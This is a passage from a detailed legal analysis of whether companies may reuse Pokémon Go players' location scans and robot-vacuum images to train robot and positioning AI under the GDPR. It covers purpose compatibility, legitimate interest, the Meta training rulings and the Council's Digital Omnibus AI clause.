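A player's agreement can't bind the people who walk through the scan. Niantic promised to blur faces and number plates, and on a help page it asked players to keep obstructions out of the picture if possible. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give bystanders a way to refuse.

Niantic's terms of service made players responsible for bystanders' rights. Players had to guarantee that their scans would not violate anyone's privacy, and from May 2025 this guarantee also covered any use by the companies that received the scans from Niantic. Players could not know what those companies would do. The clause may help Niantic blame a player in a dispute, but the bystanders who appear in the scans have not agreed to these terms or to any use of the scans.

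One Hackaday commenter, who works with geographic data, argues that people can't reasonably expect privacy in public and that the maps will benefit society. The argument has some force in the United States, where the law generally gives people little protection against being filmed in the street. But the GDPR has no exception for public places. A company can't realistically ask every recognisable bystander for consent, so under the GDPR it needs another legal basis to process their data.

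At home, the problem affects fewer people but is more personal. BGR reports that the Dutch player who scanned his apartment told Trouw he was "just playing a game". He could agree to show his own belongings, but not those of anyone who lived with him. Robot vacuum owners likewise can't consent for the rest of their household when they accept the terms.

### Children

Children can't give the same agreement as adults. When Niantic announced Pokémon GO's scanning tasks in 2020, it excluded children's accounts but said parents would later be able to turn the feature on. Niantic's help page on scanning still lists it as unavailable to children.

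This protection depends on the age a child enters, and it ends early in some countries. In the United States, Niantic treated only players under 13 as children, so a 13-year-old could scan without a parent's permission. In the EU, the limit was 16 or a lower age set by national law. Children can also appear in other people's scans, whatever the age limit.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The FTC amended its rule under this law in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies must now let parents agree to the collection and use of their child's data without also agreeing to its disclosure to others, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing a child's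 data to train or develop AI is not integral, so it needs separate consent.

The new requirement for a parent's separate consent covers disclosing children's data to third parties, not all AI training on that data. If Niantic had let young children scan before the split, training its own model on their videos would not have triggered the requirement. After the split, Niantic Spatial was a separate company, so sending it the same videos for training would have required the parent's separate consent once the new rule applied.

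### Paying people to record

Some companies pay people to record data for robots, which avoids much of the argument about hidden purposes. The contractors Yang describes, who film their chores for Micro1, know they are helping to train machines. One former scanner who commented on Hackaday now does similar paid work through gig apps, taking pictures for home audits and 3D models.

If finding the scan option, filming and uploading took a minute, a player paid $5 to $20 an hour would have earned roughly 8 to 33 cents per scan. A group of players would have shared about $2 to $8 for the 25 scans needed to raise a PokéStop to its highest level. At the 2024 rate of a million scans a week, Niantic would have paid about $4 million to $17 million a year. That is a lot of money to save, but no individual player lost much, so the players' case depends more on what Niantic told them than on unpaid wages.

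Payment doesn't necessarily make the choice freer. Someone who needs $5 for an hour of filming may find it much harder to refuse than a player who wants a Poffin. Contractors usually know more about the purpose, but they too can lose control over how their recordings are used if a company later puts the model in a different kind of machine. Paying someone for a recording also doesn't make it easier to remove from a trained model.

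Paying someone to wear a camera doesn't give a company the consent of the other people it records. Contractors can warn their families before recording and choose an hour when nobody else is in the kitchen, but they can't warn or avoid every visitor, colleague or passer-by. A company could require contractors to get these people's agreement and delete any footage of those who refuse.

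## Does EU law treat robot training as compatible with the purpose of a game?

Players who scanned landmarks under Niantic's earlier policies probably consented to augmented-reality mapping but not to delivery robots. Niantic Spatial may still have a lawful way to use their scans for robots, because the GDPR doesn't confine companies to the purposes people agreed to. Article 5(1)(b) requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits later processing that is incompatible with those purposes, which leaves room for a new purpose that is different but compatible.

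The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) sets out factors for deciding whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose it was collected for. The Working Party was the group of European data protection authorities that the EDPB replaced in 2018. The opinion covers the directive that preceded the GDPR, but it is still a useful guide because legislators later wrote nearly the same factors into Article 6(4) of the GDPR.

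### The five factors

Before a company uses personal data for a new purpose, Article 6(4) requires it to consider:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, in particular whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for those people
- its safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

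A company can skip the compatibility test if people consent to the new purpose, or if an EU or national law allows the new use to protect certain public interests, such as defence. According to *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), from the French data protection authority (CNIL), a company also doesn't need the test for purposes it had planned and disclosed when it collected the data. If Niantic had told players in 2020 that it planned to use their data for delivery robots, it wouldn't need the test for that use now.

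The factors have no fixed weights. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a new use is harder to justify the further it is from the original purpose, the more it would surprise people, and the more sensitive the data is. Good safeguards can make up for weakness on another factor.

The Working Party also wanted companies and authorities to consider how people would understand a purpose, not just how the company had worded it. Otherwise, it warned, companies would describe their purposes in ever more legalistic terms to leave room for other uses. Taken literally, Niantic's "3D understanding of real-world places" covers almost any machine that needs a map. Under the Working Party's approach, that wording isn't enough to make training such a machine compatible with the purpose of a game.

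Two of the opinion's examples show how much surprise matters. In one, a department store analyses customers' loyalty-card purchases and predicts that a teenage girl is pregnant. Her father finds out after advertisements for baby products arrive at the family home. In the other, a gardening chain analyses purchases and offers a customer a discount on a new lawnmower just as her old one starts to give trouble. Both companies use purchase records for marketing, but the gardening chain had explained its method and asked customers whether they wanted personalised offers. The Working Party found a strong indication that the department store's use was incompatible, and considered the lawnmower offer much less of a problem.

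### A forgotten database in Hungary

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how close the link between two purposes has to be. Digi is a large Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server fault in April 2018, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and didn't delete the copy after fixing the fault.

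In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to Digi's data on about 322,000 people and reported the security hole to the company, sending a line from the test database as proof. Digi closed the hole, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, because it had kept the database for nearly 18 months without any purpose. Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

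The CJEU required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the reason for collecting the data and the later use, and said the later use must fit what customers could legitimately expect. Testing and repairing the customer database had such a link to the customers' contracts, because errors in it could disrupt the service they were paying for. The CJEU therefore saw no objection in principle to making the copy, but left the final assessment to the Budapest court.

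However, the CJEU held that a company may not keep such a copy longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi explained that it had forgotten to delete the database, but the Court considered this irrelevant.

A vacuum manufacturer that uses owners' pictures to correct a fault in their machines could make much the same argument about purpose as Digi. The argument is weaker for using players' data to train a delivery robot, because better deliveries don't improve the game. The ruling on storage is awkward for AI developers in general. They have good technical reasons to keep old training data, since a better model may later learn more from it, but a company that keeps personal data only in the hope of finding a use for it has no specified purpose.

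### One scan, four uses

Suppose a Dutch player scanned a fountain in 2021 and the company still has the video with the player's account number attached, which makes it personal data. Under the privacy policy at the time, the company collected the scan to build a 3D understanding of real places and offer its users new AR experiences. It collected the scan on the basis of consent. Whether a company may use the compatibility test in that case is disputed, but assume here that it may.

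No data protection authority appears to have decided a case like this. The analysis below therefore describes how the test might apply, and an authority could reach different conclusions.

| Use of the scan | Link to the original purpose | Would players expect it? | Consequences for the player | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing game characters | Same purpose | Yes | Hardly any | No test needed |
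| Positioning for other companies' AR apps | Close | More or less | Small, if the apps receive only positions | Compatible with safeguards |
| Guiding a delivery robot | Close in engineering terms only | No | Small | Incompatible without strong safeguards |
| Guiding a machine that may serve an army | Close in engineering terms only | No, and many would object | Uncertain, possibly distressing | Incompatible without new consent |

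The table omits the nature of the data because it is the same in every row. The Working Party lists location data among the kinds that need special protection, and the CNIL lists both location data and data about minors. One scan of a fountain is fairly harmless, but several hundred scans from the same neighbourhood, all linked to one account, are not. Any new use of a scan of a player's apartment would be harder to justify as compatible.

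Niantic told players it would use their data to place game characters. The CJEU held in Digi that the question of compatibility arises only if the new purpose differs from the original one, so Niantic doesn't have to assess the GDPR's compatibility factors for that use.

The purpose starts to change when other companies' apps use the map. A museum app that puts a dinosaur next to the fountain does much the same for its visitors as the game did for players, and Niantic had announced a map for "games and future apps". But in its privacy policy, Niantic promised new experiences to "our users", and the museum's visitors may not be among them. Safeguards make this use compatible, because the museum needs to know where a visitor's phone is and has no use for the player's video or account number. If Niantic handed those over anyway, the use could easily become incompatible.

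The context in which the game collects data is the main obstacle to treating delivery robot training as compatible with the game's purpose. Even if the engineering is similar, the Working Party asks what a reasonable person in the player's position would expect. Someone who films a fountain to get items in a game has little reason to expect a food delivery company to benefit.

The company still has some good arguments. The robot's software makes no decisions about the player, and the Working Party stressed the importance of keeping reused data separate from decisions about individuals, which it called functional separation. The company could also delete the account number, filter out home interiors, tell players about the robots in advance and let them refuse. An authority might well accept the new use if the company took all these measures, but probably shouldn't otherwise, especially since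 the company could have paid people to film the same streets. The Working Party takes into account whether a company could reach its goal in a less intrusive way.

The technical step from a delivery robot to a soldier's positioning device is small, because both need to find their position where GPS is unreliable, but the possible consequences are quite different. The Working Party counts fear and distress at losing control of one's data as consequences, and regards a use as very likely incompatible if a reasonable person would find it both unexpected and clearly objectionable. Reasonable people disagree about helping armies, and a player who feels their country is threatened might be glad to do so. This disagreement is a good reason to ask players instead of assuming that they would agree.

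Neither blurring nor full anonymisation would satisfy players who object to military use. But full anonymisation would take the scan outside the GDPR and leave the company free to use it for all four purposes. A government could also pass a law that allows the use for defence, but a company can't rely on this exception merely because its customer is an army.

### Small steps and vague purposes

Each use in the table is a short step from the one above it. If a company could compare each new use with the previous one, it could move from a game to military use without any step looking incompatible. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) argues that a company must always compare a new use with the purpose for which it collected the data. It relies on the wording of Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4), which both refer to that original purpose, and on the fact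 that people can influence what happens to their data only when they hand it over. This reading is convincing because purpose limitation would otherwise offer little protection against gradual change.

Funta and Kohlenz also argue that "machine learning" is too vague to be a purpose, because a company can't foresee what a model will find in the data. They write about sales, where a shop might train a model on delivery addresses and purchases to predict what customers will buy next. A positioning model is more predictable, since its developers know it will return a position and a direction. But a company that describes its purpose as training "geospatial models", as Niantic Spatial did in 2026, tells people what it is building but not who will use it or for what.

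On one reading of EU law, training, validation and application are separate stages, each of which may involve a new purpose. This is difficult to apply to general models, because the same weights can guide a game character, a delivery robot and a soldier. If a game company already plans to sell the model to defence customers when it trains it on a player's scan, military use is one of the purposes of the training. If it finds such a customer only years later, and the weights contain no personal data, it can sell the model without processing the scan again, so the compatibility test does not apply. A player's protection may therefore depend on what the company intended during training, which outsiders will find hard to prove.

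The same factors give different results for other products. A manufacturer that trains its next vacuum on owners' pictures has a good case on the link between purposes, but it needs much better safeguards because the pictures show homes. A company that trains robots on gameplay clips has a good case on the nature of the data and the consequences for players, but a weak one on the link between purposes.

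### Does the test apply to data collected with consent?

Niantic asked for consent to collect the scans, and it is unclear whether a company can apply the compatibility test to data it collected with consent. Article 6(4) exempts a new use from the test if people consent to that use, but it contains no rule for data originally collected with consent. The 2013 opinion appears to allow the test for such data, since it calls for a stricter test if the terms of the consent were unspecific.

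The EDPB is less flexible in its guidelines on connected vehicles, completed in March 2021. It says the original consent "will never legitimise further processing", because consent has to be specific and informed. That rule alone would still let a company look for another legal basis and run the compatibility test, but the EDPB rules out the test for data obtained under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on privacy in electronic communications.

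Under Article 5(3), a company needs consent to store information on someone's device or read information already stored there, unless this is necessary to transmit a communication or provide a service the user has requested. Under the EDPB's rule, a company that obtained data with consent or under either exception needs new consent, or a law that permits the use, before it can use the data for a new purpose. The EDPB argues that companies could otherwise get around the consent requirement by collecting data for one purpose and later using it for another. In its example, a carmaker that collects driving data for maintenance may not pass it to an insurer to set premiums unless the driver consents.

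Industry groups objected to the draft. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents technology companies, complained that it would forbid any reuse under Article 6(4). EATA, an alliance of car and telecoms companies, pointed out that a provider may know who bought a service without knowing who is driving, so asking every driver would be impractical. The EDPB still kept the rule in the final version. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Connected Vehicles following Public Consultation*, the EDPB also declined to treat all the GDPR's legal bases equally for car data.

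EATA's objection is reasonable for a shared car but weak for a phone game. The person who makes a scan is holding the phone, and Niantic already showed that person a prompt before the first scan, so it could have shown another one about robots.

The guidelines cover cars and driving apps, so they don't directly apply to Pokémon Go. But a phone is also a device under Article 5(3), and the EDPB's reasoning isn't specific to cars. The app reads video and sensor data from the phone to upload a scan. Niantic could argue that it needed no consent under Article 5(3) because players had requested the upload, but on the EDPB's view it still couldn't use the compatibility test. Regardless of the test's five factors, Niantic would then need new consent to use the data for delivery robots and military devices, and possibly for other companies' apps.

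One could plausibly reply to the EDPB that Article 5(3) is about access to a device, so once the data has left the phone, only the GDPR governs what the company does with it, and the GDPR includes the compatibility test. The Digi judgment doesn't settle the dispute, because Digi had collected its customers' data to perform contracts. The EDPB's guidelines don't cover the videos that cars record of the street, because the rules on filming public places differ between countries.

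The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an article on compatibility to it. The article keeps the five factors and lists some purposes that always count as compatible, such as responding to an emergency or investigating a crime. If a company collected the data with consent, it generally needs new consent for a new purpose. The exceptions are narrow and don't include developing products, so a company that relied on consent would probably have to ask British players again before using their scans for robots.

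### Does a compatible purpose need its own legal basis?

Recital 50 of the GDPR states that a company that passes the compatibility test needs "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". But recitals can't override a law's articles, and lawyers disagree about what this one means.

Funta and Kohlenz argue that the new use always needs an independent legal basis, citing Article 8(2) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires both specified purposes and a legitimate basis for processing. The CNIL also tells companies that reuse data for AI to identify a valid legal basis, even if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Digi gives this view some support, because the CJEU wrote that any processing must comply with the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR and meet one of the conditions in Article 6. But this doesn't prove that the new use needs a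 new legal basis rather than the original one.

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), researchers must check that the new processing is lawful, but can often rely on the legal basis they already had. This is a sensible compromise because it gives Recital 50 a meaning while still requiring companies to have a legal basis.

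The dispute has a limited effect on Niantic's scans, because a player's consent to AR mapping covers only AR mapping. It can't be the legal basis for delivery robots, even if robots are a compatible purpose. Niantic Spatial would need another basis, which in practice means legitimate interest, the subject of the next section. Digi had an easier case because it could argue that repairing its database was part of performing its contracts.

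A company also can't make an incompatible purpose lawful by finding a new legal basis for it. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a rule that would have let companies pursue incompatible purposes on any legal basis except legitimate interest. The proposal specifically mentioned changes to contract terms. The Article 29 Working Party objected that companies could then always get around purpose limitation, and the final GDPR doesn't contain the rule.

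The Working Party gives the example of a photo-sharing site that promises users they will share pictures only "with whom you want, when you want". Two years later, the site announces that it may use all the pictures for any purpose, and treats users as having agreed unless they remove their pictures within 30 days. Users have to click "I accept" to continue using the site. The Working Party considers it unlikely that consent obtained this way could make up for such a large change.

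Niantic's broader licence of May 2025 likewise didn't change the purpose for which it had collected a scan in 2021.

### Product development as research

Companies don't have to weigh the five factors if they reuse data for scientific research or statistics with appropriate safeguards, because Article 5(1)(b) doesn't treat these purposes as incompatible with the original one. According to the EDPB (2026), this applies even if the company didn't originally collect the data for research. Under Recital 159 of the GDPR, research should be read broadly to include privately funded work and "technological development and demonstration", which seems to cover building a positioning model.

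However, the EDPB accepts only work that is "genuinely scientific". Its draft guidelines presume that a project qualifies if it:

- follows a systematic method
- respects ethical standards
- is verifiable and transparent
- is autonomous and independent
- aims to contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- could add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways

A company whose project falls short on any of these points has to show why it should still count as research.

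Niantic's researchers published their work on MicKey, the network that compares two photographs, and trained it on data that other scientists could also use, so that project would have a good chance of qualifying as research. Training the model that runs in customers' robots is harder to defend as research if nobody outside the company can check the results and the company's aim is to sell a service. Under the CNIL's guidance, the company also can't move research data into a product unless it first anonymises the data or shows that the commercial use passes the compatibility test.

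Robot training is even harder to justify as a statistical purpose. Training a model is a statistical procedure, but the CNIL recognises a statistical purpose only if a company produces anonymous, aggregated figures for their own sake. Machine learning uses the calculations to build something else. The Working Party took a broader view in 2013, when it wrote that statistical purposes could include commercial market research on very large datasets.

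Funta and Kohlenz reject both exceptions for most sales software because it is designed to influence individual customers. That argument doesn't apply to Niantic Spatial, whose positioning model isn't designed to sell players anything. The company therefore has a better claim to the exceptions than an online shop does, but the CNIL's objection to treating training as statistics applies to both businesses.

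### When another company gets the data

The Working Party regards the transfer of data to another company as a reason for caution, particularly if people couldn't foresee it. In one example, a school gives a charity the contact details of pupils and their parents so that the charity can invite them to a workshop on internet safety. The Working Party leans towards incompatibility because the school could have passed on the invitation itself, even though the purpose is close to the school's own and the workshop would probably benefit the children. Niantic Spatial can likewise send Coco's robots their positions without giving Coco any scans.

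A contractor that only follows the company's instructions doesn't add a new purpose. Scale AI, for example, labelled pictures for iRobot's own object recognition. But if a contractor wants to train its own models on a client's data, that is a new purpose. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the CNIL doesn't let clients give blanket permission for this in advance. The CNIL thinks a cloud provider's use of client data to improve its cloud services could be compatible with the original purpose, but using the data to find new customers most likely would not be.

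Under the CNIL's guidance, a company that gives data to another company for that company's own purposes has to check that the transfer is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. The recipient must not use a dataset that was obviously compiled or shared unlawfully, and it needs its own legal basis. If it relies on consent that the sender collected, it has to be able to prove that the consent was valid. A contract clause in which the sender promises to obtain valid consent doesn't count as proof. The CNIL recommends a contract that records where the data came from and what people were told about its use.

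These duties matter after May 2025, when Pokémon Go belonged to Scopely and players' scans went to Niantic Spatial. That month's privacy policy disclosed that a third party would receive the scans, so transferring new scans may not have needed a compatibility test.

When Niantic split up, the older scans stayed with its mapping business, Niantic Spatial. Niantic couldn't get rid of the original purpose from 2021 by setting up another company. If Niantic Spatial is the old company under a new name, that purpose still binds it, and if it is a new company that received the scans from Niantic, the transfer had to be compatible with that purpose.

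The same is true of iRobot, whose shares Picea took over in 2026. A change of owner doesn't give a company new purposes for its customers' data. If iRobot gave customers' pictures to Picea to train vacuums for other brands, it would have to check whether that use was compatible with the purpose for which it had collected them.

### The duty to tell people first

Even if a company finds its new purpose compatible, Article 13(3) of the GDPR requires it to tell people about that purpose before using their data for it. The CNIL stresses that this gives people a chance to exercise their rights, which can include objecting to the new use. However, notice alone doesn't make an incompatible purpose compatible. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a company that changes its purpose must first specify the new one. Often it must also notify people, and it may have to let them opt in or out.

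Niantic could easily have informed active players with a message in the game. Reaching former players is harder, especially if the sale separated the scans from the account records. A company that received data from someone else doesn't have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Niantic Spatial could plausibly use this exception for bystanders whose names it never knew. The exception would be less convincing for players, because Niantic could have contacted them before the sale.

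Niantic Spatial can point out that Niantic's 2024 announcement and its own 2025 privacy policy both came out before it announced the deal with Coco. But a player who stopped playing Pokémon Go in 2022, before Niantic Spatial existed, had no reason to read that company's privacy policy.

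## Can a company rely on legitimate interest, and is EU law about to change?

In its first privacy policy, from May 2025, Niantic Spatial gave legitimate interest as its legal basis for training AI on scans. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for its own or someone else's legitimate interest, unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. AI developers like this legal basis because they don't have to get permission from millions of people.

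The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, final since 10 November, warn companies not to choose this legal basis automatically because it seems less demanding than consent, but they don't treat it as a last resort either. A company has to assess and document whether its interest is legitimate, whether the processing is necessary for that interest, and whether the rights and interests of the people affected outweigh it. It has to do this before it starts processing, so an assessment written after training is too late.

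### Interest, necessity and balance

The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real at the time, so a product that a company might build one day doesn't count. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB gave the examples of developing a chatbot to help users and a system to detect fraud. The EU Court of Justice held in October 2024 that a commercial interest can also be legitimate if it isn't against the law. That case concerned the Dutch tennis association, which had sold its members' details to sponsors, including a lottery company.

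The same judgment shows why necessity is harder to prove. A company fails this condition if it could reasonably achieve its aim just as well in a way that intrudes less on people's rights. The Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members beforehand whether they wanted their details passed on. For AI, the EDPB asks whether the developer could train the model with less personal data, or none. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, recommend that developers consider synthetic data before they collect anything.

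Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against the effects on people, which depend on how revealing the data is, what the model will do and who might misuse it. It can strengthen its case only with safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR requires, such as masking personal details, leaving time between collection and training so that people can react, or letting anyone opt out without giving a reason.

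### What people could reasonably expect

Much of the balance depends on whether people could have expected the use. Recital 47 of the GDPR refers to what they could reasonably expect "at the time and in the context of the collection", so an announcement in 2024 can't change what a player could have expected in 2021.

For AI training, the EDPB's 2024 opinion lists several things to consider:

- whether the data was public, and whether people knew that it was
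- whether they had any relationship with the company
- what kind of service they were using
- where the company got the data, and what privacy settings applied there
- what else the company or others might do with the model

The EDPB doesn't accept a privacy policy as sufficient evidence of what people expected. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could create the expectation it needs by adding a sentence to a document that few people read. But failing to tell people still counts against the company.

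A surprising use isn't automatically unlawful, since people's expectations are only one factor. A company may still pass the test if the data reveals little, the consequences are small, and people can easily refuse.

### Scans held by a spun-off company

Niantic Spatial could easily show a legitimate interest in training a positioning model for delivery robots. The service is lawful, and the company has had a customer for it since March 2026. A stated interest in developing "geospatial models" would be too vague.

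The model needs the shape of a fountain and the position of the camera, but not the player's account number or the faces of people on a nearby bench, so using those for training would probably fail the necessity condition. The company could instead pay people to film the same places. That would spare the players, but the paid workers would record just as many passers-by, so it isn't clearly the less intrusive option for everyone.

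The balance is less favourable to the company. As with the compatibility test, players would be surprised that their scans were used for delivery robots. Someone who scanned a landmark in 2021 also had no relationship with Niantic Spatial, which didn't exist yet. Passers-by had no relationship with either company, and if they noticed someone filming, they probably assumed it was a holiday video.

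On the other hand, a scan of a fountain is fairly harmless. Niantic Spatial would have a reasonable case for legitimate interest if it adopted the safeguards that would help it pass the compatibility test, including letting players refuse before training. Without that chance to refuse, the case would be much weaker, because Niantic originally asked players for consent, and players who were asked to permit one use don't expect a company to start another without asking.

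The company would have a poor case for using a recording of De Hingh's apartment. It could get about as much useful data from public places, and few people would expect a recording of their living room to help a robot find a restaurant. Using even a scan of a fountain for military positioning would be hard to justify, because some players would strongly object.

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to processing based on legitimate interest. They must give reasons based on their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If Niantic Spatial can no longer tell who made a scan, it may be unable to act on an objection. But Article 11 lets a player supply extra information to help identify the scan, such as when and where it was recorded.

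### Meta's training on public posts

The leading European dispute about training AI on old consumer data began in 2024, when Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. Noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and in June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU. The DPC then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the board issued that December.

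Meta revived the plan in April 2025. On 21 May the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said Meta had made improvements, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form and a longer notice period. It asked Meta to report in October on how well its safeguards were working. The DPC let the training go ahead but did not formally decide that it was lawful. The DPC calls such contact with companies "supervision", and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of this work.

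A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta's AI training before it began on 27 May. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction on 23 May, after the quick review usual in urgent proceedings. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI and no less intrusive alternative that would work as well. A model trained only on anonymised posts would not have served the same purpose, since Meta couldn't realistically anonymise such a large collection completely.

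In weighing the interests, the court relied heavily on the fact that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them. Meta had also told users about the training through its apps and elsewhere, and users could keep their posts out by objecting or making them private. Meta said it would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The judges doubted that people who had posted before Meta announced its plans in 2024 could have expected the training, but they did not consider this decisive, given the safeguards.

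The consumer organisation also argued that the posts would contain sensitive data, such as health information, which a company can't process based on legitimate interest alone. The court replied that Meta wasn't looking for such information about particular people. This is probably the most contested part of the judgment, because the EU Court of Justice has interpreted the ban on processing sensitive data broadly in other cases.

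In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein refused another injunction against Meta, sought by the Dutch foundation SOMI. It held that the matter wasn't urgent enough, since SOMI had known about the plans for some time. The court didn't decide whether the training was lawful, so its ruling doesn't support the Cologne court's reasoning. Neither court held a full trial, and neither ruling binds courts elsewhere in the EU.

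### From public posts to cameras

The Cologne ruling could help Niantic Spatial somewhat. The court accepted AI development as a legitimate interest and let Meta use old posts that people had written for a quite different purpose. A scan of a statue also reveals less about a person than most Facebook posts do.

But when a player scans a public place, the video goes only to Niantic, and search engines can't find it. If the Cologne judges allowed the training largely because anyone could already read the posts, their reasoning doesn't cover a private upload. This is even clearer for pictures from a robot vacuum, whose owner has published nothing.

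Meta could also reach its users, because it still ran the service they had posted on and knew their accounts. After Niantic's split, one company had the scans and another had the game, so they would have to cooperate to give players a similar choice. Neither has a way to contact most passers-by. A company could let residents exclude their building by entering its address, but it can't offer anything comparable to someone who walked past a fountain while it was being scanned.

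Posts raise a milder version of the bystander problem, since people write about their friends and upload photos of them. The Cologne court accepted this given Meta's safeguards. However, a post usually contains something a friend chose to share, while a street camera records everyone in front of it.

Necessity also depends on what a company is training. A language model learns from the variety of what people write, so removing everything personal might well make it worse. A positioning model doesn't need pedestrians in its images, and removing them may even improve it, because the same people won't be there when the next robot arrives. A vacuum manufacturer might use real or simulated test rooms, and it would have to explain why those aren't good enough. Companies that train machines on camera data should therefore find it harder than Meta to show that they need the personal data in it.

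### The AI clause disappears and returns

The Digital Omnibus is the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 to amend the GDPR and other EU digital laws. It included a new Article 88c, under which companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI where appropriate, unless people's rights outweighed that interest or another law required consent. It also gave people an unconditional right to object.

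In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion. They were willing to accept a clause on AI if it came with safeguards, but were much more critical of the Commission's plan to change the definition of personal data. White reports that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept".

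Many governments in the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, were sceptical of both changes. Latvia told the Council in March that the proposed articles could undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The objection is reasonable because a clause for AI raises the question of why other software should face different rules.

The Council rejected Article 88c in its draft of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The next draft, of 21 May, also left the clause out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The rejection later proved less definitive than Agence Europe's headline suggested.

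The governments had hoped to agree a position on the whole package in June, but eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Czech technology association AAVIT welcomed the delay. It had earlier signed a joint appeal about the package with more than 30 others.

Ireland, which took over the Council's presidency in July, brought the clause back as Article 88bis. A leaked draft drew protests in September. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions, objected that the draft dropped the Commission's safeguards, including those on transparency and the right to object. The Council still included Article 88bis in the position it agreed on 21 October, but added a reference to safeguards and objections.

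The Council's position runs to 179 pages (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), but it is not law. Parliament first has to agree its own position, which Rudl (2026) expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org). Parliament and the Council will then negotiate with the Commission. Parliament may well be stricter, since a draft report by two of its committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

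### Did Germany support it?

Accounts of Germany's role seem to contradict each other. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb (2026) writes in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* that the Council approved it "with the support of Germany".

Germany probably liked the AI clause but voted against the package for other reasons. According to Rudl, it objected to the lack of an impact assessment and to how long websites must wait before asking again about cookies, among other things. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, adds that the German government wanted better protection for trade secrets. A month before the vote, noyb (2026), in *KI: EU-Mitgliedstaaten planen „digitale Enteignung“ der Europäer*, published German proposals that went further than the Irish draft and would have limited people's rights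 to information and correction. Noyb is therefore probably right about Germany's attitude to AI training, but its wording gives the wrong impression of the vote.

### Would AI training become lawful automatically?

Noyb says that under Article 88bis, AI processing would "automatically be lawful", because the law would assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights. Cornelißen, by contrast, says the balancing test remains, because the article lets companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), and the test is part of that provision.

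| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) | The same |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21 |
| Safeguards | Specific ones, such as using less data and telling people more | A general duty to protect people's rights |
| Where the safeguards apply | To AI processing based on legitimate interest | To all AI processing of personal data |

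The wording supports Cornelißen. If a law directs companies to use Article 6(1)(f), that article's conditions also apply unless the law expressly removes them. In Breyer (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a member state can't fix the result of this balance in advance for a whole category of data without allowing for a different result in individual cases. The ruling limited national laws, not EU ones, but it shows how central the individual assessment is to this legal basis. The Court would probably require much clearer wording before concluding that EU legislators had abolished that assessment.

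In its September criticism, Noyb wrote that companies would no longer need to balance interests in each case, but also that the balance would favour AI in almost every case. The second claim makes sense only if someone still has to do the balancing, so the criticism was less absolute than it first appears.

That prediction is the more serious objection, and ETUCE puts it more carefully. The unions accept that the balancing test would formally remain, but fear that the article would create a presumption in favour of AI and tilt the test against students and teachers. A company could tell a regulator that EU legislators had recognised AI development as valuable. This might help in a close case, but it wouldn't explain why the company needed a particular video of someone's kitchen.

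Noyb also dismisses the safeguards, because the right to object and the duty to protect data already apply without the new article. That is correct for training based on legitimate interest. But Cornelißen reports that the Council's safeguards would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, while the current right to object doesn't cover, for example, processing based on a contract. Losing the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object would matter more to most players and vacuum owners, because under the Council's version, simply not wanting to help train robots might not be a strong enough reason to object.

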